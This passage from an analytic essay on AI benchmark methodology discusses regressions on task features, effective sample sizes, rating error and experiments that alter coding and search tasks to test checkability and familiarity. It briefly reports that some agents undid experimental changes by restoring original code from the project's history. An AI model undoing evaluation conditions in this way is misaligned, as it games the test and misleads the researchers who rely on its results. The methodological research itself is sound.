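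A narrow range of task lengths can also lower R² while barely changing the slope. *How to game the METR plot* suggested that a straight line fits the relationship between length and success well only for METR's shortest tasks. A commenter on the post refitted the line without the tasks that take people less than about a minute. R² fell from 0.83 to 0.51, but the slope hardly changed, with success dropping by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of length instead of 7.2. One of METR's researchers replied that a shorter range naturally lowers R². If every task took 47 minutes, length could not explain any of the variation in success, however much it matters in general.

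Correlations and measures of feature importance depend partly on which tasks a study included. Weights are better for comparing studies, provided the studies score each feature on the same scale.

### Too few independent tasks

Related tasks tend to be unexpectedly hard or easy together, so ten variants of one puzzle provide less evidence than ten unrelated tasks. For a feature that has the same value throughout each family of tasks,

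effective number of tasks = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of tasks per family and r is the correlation between the unexplained results of two tasks in the same family. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, or about 2.9 tasks each. If r were 0.5, they would be worth about 117 independent tasks, and somewhat fewer because the families differ in size.

The loss can be far greater when the groups are large. Zhou and colleagues' 16,108 questions come from 20 benchmarks, averaging about 805 questions each. For a feature that differs only between benchmarks, a correlation of 0.05 within benchmarks would reduce them to the equivalent of about 390 independent questions. The loss is much smaller for features that vary within a benchmark. Differences within a family are especially useful because related tasks share a topic, format and scoring method.

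METR accounts for task families by giving each task in a family of size n a weight of 1/√n and by resampling whole families when it estimates uncertainty. Nguyen and Fithian test their models on families held out from fitting and treat the family as the unit of evidence. A study of task features that treats every task as independent will usually report intervals that are too narrow.

In small collections of tasks, features also coincide with particular topics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of METR's one-to-two-hour tasks but on none of the two-to-four-hour tasks. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that topic, not length, explains the drop. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and Anthropic may have been cautious about training its models in a potentially dangerous skill. With six such tasks, no regression could separate the effect of length from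 that of topic.

Having many features also makes their weights harder to estimate. If 25 features had no effect, a regression on 162 independent tasks would still attribute about 15% of the variation in success to them by chance, and with 80 independent tasks it would attribute about 32%. The 25 features also form 300 pairs, and any pair might have a combined effect. METR's suite is too small for models of this size. In its January 2026 note on limitations, METR said it had too few tasks to add more than a couple of parameters even to its curve relating task length to success.

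Publishing only the features that pass a significance test exaggerates their effects. If a weight has a standard error of 0.08, its estimate must exceed about 0.16 in absolute value to pass the usual 5% test. A feature with a true weight of 0.05 would pass only if chance made its estimate more than three times the true size.

### Weights that change between models

Most studies combine results from several AI systems and look for one weight for all of them. This works reasonably well for task length, where METR, like Nguyen and Fithian, got better predictions from one slope shared by all models. The true slopes may differ, but METR's data are too sparse to estimate the differences usefully.

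Other weights may change quickly. On four of the RE-Bench research-engineering problems, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 25% of attempts on average, and its successor, Opus 4.6, on more than 95%. METR describes these as optimisation problems and notes that Opus 4.6 seems unusually good at optimisation in general. When METR removed all publicly available tasks, including RE-Bench, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7, whereas most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%.

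A label for tasks that an AI can solve by gradually improving a score would probably have very different weights for these two models. The 2026 analysis averaged the two models with two others, so its result may not describe any of the four. Adding older models would make the average more precise but less relevant to current systems.

### Should human time be held fixed?

METR's messiness regression and the 2026 analysis both test whether a task is harder for AI than other tasks that take humans the same amount of time. This comparison makes sense if human time measures how difficult a task is in general.

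There is good evidence for that on METR's tasks. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimated task difficulty from AI results alone, using an extended version of the Rasch model:

P(success) = sigmoid(a × (ability − difficulty))

The extra number, a, measures how sharply each task separates strong systems from weak ones. On METR's tasks, estimated difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to people taking 2.26 times as long. The R² is high partly because METR's tasks range so widely, from about a second to 30 hours. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contest problems, Liu and colleagues used AI results to predict human times with an R² of 0.45, after leaving out problems that no model had solved.

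The link is weaker elsewhere. For mathematics problems, *RIDE* (2025) found a rank correlation of only 0.34 between difficulty for language models and human-rated difficulty, though these ratings are not completion times. METR also notes that price did not correlate with AI success in SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, and does not know why.

Liu and colleagues use their line to estimate human times for benchmarks that have none. Because these estimates are AI difficulty converted to minutes, controlling for them would remove nearly all the variation the features are supposed to explain.

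Controlling for how long a task takes humans can remove part of the effect an analyst wants to measure, even if the times are accurate. Suppose an unclear goal lengthens a task from one hour to two and lowers an AI's log-odds of success by 1.0. If each doubling of length lowers the log-odds by 0.6, the regression attributes 0.6 to length and only 0.4 to the unclear goal. If the total drop were 0.6, the unclear goal would get a weight of zero, even though it could reduce the chance of success from 50% to 35%.

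The right figure depends on the question. A manager deciding whether to clarify a goal before giving the task to an AI needs the total effect of 1.0. The effect of 0.4, which holds human time fixed, is the one to use when asking whether unclear goals hinder AI more than they hinder people. The dispute over uneven performance is mostly about this second question, so holding human time fixed is reasonable there, but the resulting weight understates the total effect of messiness in practice.

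Tasks of equal length also differ in the work they involve. A tidy two-hour task may consist of two hours of programming, while a messy one may have an hour of programming and an hour of finding out what the client wants. Comparing the two shows the effect of replacing programming with messy work. If AI is unusually good at programming, messiness will seem to hurt AI performance more than it would if it replaced other kinds of work.

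How long a task takes a person depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the maintainers of one of METR's software projects, who already knew the code. Four issues have times for both groups.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 |
| 9-2 | 5 min | 69 min | 14 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | about 18.6 |

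The comparison is rough because the contractor's solution to issue 8 earned only a quarter of the available points, and the contractor on issue 9-2 worked on a slightly different version. AI systems did about as well as predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than predicted from the maintainers' times. In METR's formula, with a slope of 0.6 per doubling, switching from maintainer to contractor time would change a task's predicted log-odds by 1.5 to 2.5.

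Switching between maintainer and contractor time can change the features' weights because contractors are not slower by the same factor on every task. The ratio of contractor to maintainer time ranges from 5.5 to 18.6 in just four issues, and contractors probably lose the most time on tasks that require knowledge of the code. Holding contractor time fixed would therefore remove more of the effect of needing that knowledge than holding maintainer time fixed would. METR recommends reading its task lengths as the time needed by someone with little or no prior context.

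Errors in human task times are small compared with the range of times across the whole suite. If true task lengths were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 30 hours, then under METR's error model a single timing would have a reliability of about 0.88 and an expert's estimate would have a reliability of about 0.81.

Between one and eight hours, the same calculation gives 0.37 and 0.25. Four successful timings would raise the reliability to about 0.70, but most of METR's longer tasks have no human timings. Human time is therefore a poor control among the long tasks that current models still fail, which are the most informative. If a feature is more common on longer tasks, its weight can include whatever effect of length the control misses.

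A control for task length can also distort a feature's weight if it has the wrong shape. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A straight line with a slope of 0.6 would wrongly predict a drop of 2.3 in log-odds over that range, so a feature concentrated among the 30-minute tasks would appear to help AI even if it had no effect. In recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, Kwa and colleagues found that people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may partly explain why difficulty changes so little over that range.

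### Remedies and the questions they answer

| Remedy | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | Which weights predict well on new tasks? | The penalty influences how overlapping features share credit |
| Merging features | Does the group matter? | Cannot show which member matters |
| Removing one feature at a time | How much accuracy depends on this feature alone? | A feature with a near-duplicate looks useless |
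| Shapley-type importance | How can accuracy be divided among the features? | A feature with no effect can get credit |
| Correcting for rating error | What would the weights be with accurate ratings? | Requires knowledge of the errors |
| Hierarchical model | How uncertain are the weights when tasks are related? | Does not fix missing or badly rated features |
| Balanced sampling | What are the weights when features vary separately? | Tasks can still differ in unrecorded ways |

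Removal and Shapley-type importance can give quite different answers for the same data. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, show that removing a feature from a linear model and refitting it reduces the explained variance by

loss = weight² × V × (1 − R²)

In the example where only familiarity matters, if the ratings were accurate, removing familiarity would cause a loss of 0.30² × 0.51 = 0.046 and removing checkability would cause none. This correctly shows that checkability is irrelevant, but it makes familiarity look about half as important as its weight implies. Zhou and colleagues' removal tests may understate the importance of novelty and length in the same way.

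The Shapley method averages a feature's contribution over every order in which an analyst could add the features. Checkability explains 0.21² = 0.044 of the variance if the analyst adds it first and none if the analyst adds it second, so its average is 0.022. Familiarity's average is 0.068, so checkability gets about a quarter of the credit even though its true weight is zero. The SHAP values in Al-Haque and Johnson's study of coding tasks could be distorted in the same way.

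Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer a version of removal that divides the loss by V × (1 − R²). For familiarity this gives 0.046 ÷ 0.51 = 0.09, which is the square of its true weight. When features nearly duplicate each other, the divisor is close to zero, which makes the result very uncertain. For perfect duplicates, *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) argues that an infinitely wide interval is appropriate, since no method can tell them apart.

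Merging features avoids having to divide credit among them. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, a 2026 post, proposes recording several properties of each task, such as the cost of the labour and what someone would pay for a solution, and looking for a few underlying factors. It also suggests running a separate regression for each property, but in the familiarity example that analysis gives checkability its misleading 0.21. Its proposal to study where the largest prediction errors occur could be more useful here, because those errors may point to a feature that nobody recorded.

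Researchers can correct for rating error when they know how reliable the ratings are. In the familiarity example, subtracting the error variance from the variance of the ratings recovers the true weights of 0.30 and zero. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the underlying features and their weights together. Researchers who don't know the reliability can repeat the analysis with several plausible values and report how reliable the ratings would have to be for a conclusion to hold.

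METR tried another correction for noise in its human times. It added extra noise, measured how the time horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons without noise. This lowered the estimates for leading models by about 30%, with a plausible range of 0 to 60%. Researchers could apply the same method to ratings of novelty or checkability, though the results might be just as uncertain.

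Hierarchical models deal with several of the other problems at once. Nguyen and Fithian's model already has a curve for human time and random terms for families and tasks, so the natural extension is to add the features:

difficulty = f(log₂ human time) + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + family term + task term

A further extension could give each AI system its own weights while pulling poorly measured weights towards the average. The intervals would then account for both related tasks and differences between systems. They would probably be wide on METR's current tasks, but they would represent the uncertainty more accurately than intervals from an ordinary regression.

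Choosing a more balanced set of tasks would help more than any of these calculations. If 95% of tasks are checkable and checkability has a correlation of 0.7 with familiarity, a study needs about 1,650 tasks to learn as much about checkability as it would from 160 tasks with an even split and no correlation. Researchers could rate a large pool, such as the 5,230 tasks in Krsteski and Meyer's study, and select more of the rare combinations, like familiar tasks that are hard to check.

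Researchers who select tasks for a rare combination of features would have to check the ratings carefully. If 2% of the pool truly has the combination, and raters mistakenly assign 5% of the other tasks to it, about 70% of the selected tasks would be mistakes. A second, independent rating of the selected tasks would remove many of these mistakes. Even correctly rated tasks could differ in ways that nobody recorded, so it also helps to alter one feature of a task and keep the rest the same.

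## What happens when one feature is changed and the rest are kept?

Researchers can avoid much of the bias from unrecorded features by making two versions of the same task that differ in one feature and running the same AI system on both. Suppose the original task has difficulty d and the change adds c. In the Rasch model, the difference in log-odds of success is

(ability − d) − (ability − d − c) = c

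Everything the two versions share cancels out, including properties that nobody thought to rate.

For a fair comparison, both versions need the same scoring, scaffold and budget, and the change must affect only the intended feature. For example, *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) describes two ways of replacing the names in a program. Giving every occurrence of a name the same new name leaves the program otherwise unchanged, but giving each occurrence its own random name hides which lines refer to the same variable. A drop in performance could then be due to lost information instead of unfamiliar names.

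An AI system's results on the same task also vary from run to run. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran agents 20 times on the original form of each of 54 coding tasks and 20 times on altered forms. Even with that many runs, they could distinguish a difference in success rate on a single task from chance only if it was about 25 percentage points or more.

### METR's renamed files

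Kwa and colleagues at METR altered an HCAST task in which the AI has to find a fact in a collection of nested folders. In one version, it has to find how many tasks the best-performing agent completed "according to the AR report". They replaced the folder names with random integers and gave the files meaningless names, such as "final" or "my_file". They also removed the mention of the AR report and told the AI to look in one of the resources.

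| Version | Human time | o1's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 min | 34% |
| Meaningless names, vaguer prompt | 53 min | 50% |

The altered task took people more than twice as long. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, METR's time-horizon formula would predict a drop in o1's success rate from 34% to about 21%, but the rate rose to 50%. Kwa and colleagues found the reason in the records of o1's attempts. Given the original prompt, o1 often searched for the words "AR report", found nothing because the document is called the "ARA report", and guessed. When the prompt didn't include those words, o1 searched more broadly and found the document more often.

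A result from one task and one model is enough to show that a change can make a task much harder for people without making it harder for AI. It can't show how messiness affects AI in general, and it doesn't refute METR's messiness regression, which describes an average over many tasks. METR also changed the prompt and the names at the same time, so the vaguer prompt may have helped o1 while the meaningless names hurt it. To separate the two effects, METR would have needed one version with only the new prompt and another with only the new names. The direction of the combined effect is also uncertain. METR ran the two versions about a hundred times in total, and if it divided the runs equally, the 95% interval for the 16-point gain extends from −3 to 35 points.

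### Longer chains of reasoning

In *VADE*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses AI to build analysis tasks from public documents such as company filings. They took finance tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model constructing the tasks, had already solved, and added layers of reasoning, each depending on the result of the one before. A first round of 29 designs produced three extended tasks, a follow-up produced one more, and a second round of 59 designs produced two. Each of the six tasks gained one to three layers.

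GPT-5.6 Sol reached the correct core conclusion in all 12 runs on these tasks. A difficulty screen, in which AI models rate a task without solving it, had predicted success rates of 17% to 78%. Even if every run had a 78% chance of success, the chance of 12 correct conclusions in a row would be only about 5%. On one task, however, the extra layers increased the solving time from 188 to 297 seconds.

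The selection of tasks may have favoured this result. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the originals, and the system keeps a task only if a second AI agent can reproduce its answer from the evidence, so the hardest extensions may have dropped out. A correct core conclusion also doesn't mean every required figure was right. Still, the result suggests that counting reasoning steps is a poor way to rate difficulty when the model can do each step. GPT-5.6 Sol first reached wrong core conclusions on four new tasks built around judgements it had previously got wrong, such as applying an exact threshold to rounded figures. These tasks were not altered versions of the originals, so they are weaker evidence about what causes failure.

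### Better and worse tests

In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) varied the tests available to agents that fix software bugs. In the baseline, an agent may run its own checks before submitting a patch. In the other conditions, a program runs a fixed test on the agent's first patch. If the patch fails, the agent sees the output and can revise the patch up to five times. The benchmark's hidden tests score the final patch in every condition.

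| Source of the test | GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Pro | Qwen3.5-35B, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 61.6% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | – | – | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 85.7% | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's hidden tests | 89.7% | 73.4% | 69.4% |

Feedback from the hidden tests raised success by 8 to 12 percentage points, or 0.4 to 0.7 in log-odds. Qwen's own tests lowered its success by 4 points. They both rejected the faulty code and accepted the reference solution on only 22% of tasks, compared with 88% for GPT-5.6's tests. An inaccurate test can lead an agent to change code that was already correct.

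The comparison changes more than checkability, because an agent with a test also gets extra rounds of revision, and a hidden test can reveal requirements missing from the bug report. Extra rounds alone probably don't explain the gains, since Qwen also had them with its own tests and did worse. The revealed requirements could explain some of the gain from the hidden tests. Agents in the baseline could already run code and write tests, so the experiment measures the value of better checks, not of being able to check at all.

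*BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark in which AI builds server software, provides more limited feedback. During the task, DeepSeek V4 Pro could use a tool to check whether its program passed the final tests, but the tool reported only whether it passed and, if not, the stage at which it failed. The model completed seven of 56 tasks with the tool and two without it.

### Familiar code under new names

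In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software in SWE-bench Verified look unfamiliar without changing what it does or how the tests score a fix. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered functions within files and rewrote code near the bug. In their renaming example, QuerySet becomes LedgerSuite everywhere.

| Model | Original | New names only | All changes |
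|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | 42.3% |

New names caused most of the drop in success, while rewording the bug reports lowered it by at most 2 points. Gemini's drop was larger, but it can't be compared with the others because Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation.

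The new names might simply be confusing, since "ledger" is an odd word for a database query. To test this, Chen, Yang and colleagues applied all the changes to 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4 mini. The model's success rate was 17.3% with or without the changes, which they interpret as evidence that the changes remove familiarity without making tasks harder. But this control is weak, because chance could easily hide a drop as large as the one on the older tasks. That drop was about 0.46 in log-odds, which would lower the success rate on the new tasks from 17.3% to 11.6%, a loss of only about six tasks.

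### Missing instructions and irrelevant code

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted details from task instructions, such as which file to use or what counts as a "top" customer. On 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of software tool use, five models solved 87% to 100% of the original tasks in at least one of three attempts. With details missing, they solved 39% to 47%. When they could ask a simulated user for them, they solved 65% to 78%.

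Much of the initial drop comes from how Pu and colleagues selected the tasks. They kept only originals that three of the models had solved, then chose altered versions so that half were ones agents had failed in every trial. The gain from asking is more informative because it is measured on the same altered tasks, with and without access to the missing details. That gain depends on how often a model asks. On altered SWE-bench Pro tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and its success rate stayed at 79%.

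Irrelevant code had smaller effects. Mahmud and colleagues rewrote coding tasks, applying three of 14 kinds of change to each altered version. Some kinds added code that never runs, including decoys with words from the bug report. Average success fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark they tested, but only six of the drops were distinguishable from chance. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two thirds of it. Qwen3.6-27B lost 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified in one scaffold and 5.5 in the other, so even a well-controlled change does not affect every agent equally.

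These results can't show how much harm the decoys did by themselves, because each version mixed several kinds of rewriting. Some agents also undid the changes. One found them in the project's history and restored the original code before fixing the bug.

### Can demand profiles explain causes?

Zhou and colleagues say that demand profiles allow causal explanation and counterfactual analysis, such as asking what would happen if a task demanded less or a system had more ability. It is easy to lower one rating from 4 to 1 and calculate the new probability of success, but that probability comes from other questions that already had the lower rating, and those questions may differ in other ways. Zhou and colleagues rate atypicality as a confounder, which may correct for only some of these differences. They fitted their models to one version of each question, so they have no evidence about what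 happens when a question's demands change.

Such a prediction could fail on METR's renamed files. A rater would probably score the altered task as demanding more attention and search, so the profile would predict less success for o1. The difficulty screen for the finance tasks was wrong in a similar way. Demand profiles can suggest causes, but testing those causes requires changing the questions. Researchers could rewrite a few hundred questions to lower one demand, confirm that the other ratings stay the same, and compare the predicted change in success with the actual change.

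Ge and colleagues are more cautious about their ratings of coding tasks. They suspect that the tests, solutions and surrounding code create difficulty, but say their experiments can't rule out that these materials only reveal difficulty already present in the problem statement. They propose building counterfactual tasks that vary one aspect of these materials. The surrounding code is the best candidate to vary, because agents never see the reference solution, so editing it can't affect their work, and making hidden tests stricter would lower success by changing the scoring.

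### Four versions of each task

To vary checkability and familiarity separately, researchers could make four versions of each coding task. The success rates here are invented.

| | Tests supplied | No tests supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | 80% | 70% |
| New names | 65% | 45% |

Supplying tests raises success by 10 points when the code is familiar and by 20 when it is not, an average of 15. Familiar names raise it by 15 points with tests and 25 without, an average of 20. Every task appears in all four combinations, so the two features are uncorrelated by design. Comparing the 10-point and 20-point gains is also a way to test whether feedback matters more when the code is unfamiliar to the AI.

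The supplied tests should differ from the ones used for scoring. The instructions should state every requirement in all four versions, so that the tests add only feedback and not information about the goal. Agents without supplied tests should get the same budget and number of revisions. They could still write their own tests, so the design would measure the value of supplied tests. Forbidding them to run code would be a stronger change, but it would also stop them from exploring how the program behaves. Some tasks should be newer than the model, to check that new names don't lower success when the model has little to remember.

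Each task should also have several sets of new names, in case one set happens to be confusing. For a fixed number of runs R, Mahmud and colleagues show that the variance of a task's estimated success rate is

(K × σ² + ν) ÷ R

Here K is the number of runs on each altered version, σ² is how much the chance of success varies between versions, and ν is the average random variation between runs on the same version. The variance is smallest when K is 1, so running many versions once each is better than running a few repeatedly.

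With 100 tasks and five runs in each cell, the experiment would take 2,000 runs per model. If the true effect of supplying tests varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for the average effect would extend at most about 6 points to either side. Comparing the effect of tests on familiar and unfamiliar code equally precisely would require more tasks.

New names make a particular codebase unfamiliar, but the kind of work stays familiar. Researchers could vary how familiar the kind of work is by using common and rare programming languages, as MirrorCode does. Changing the tasks can't show what checkability contributes during training, because the model has already been trained. To measure that, researchers would need to compare otherwise identical models trained with and without automatic feedback on the same kind of work. Timing people on all four versions,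 as METR did with its two, would show whether each change hinders AI more than it hinders people.
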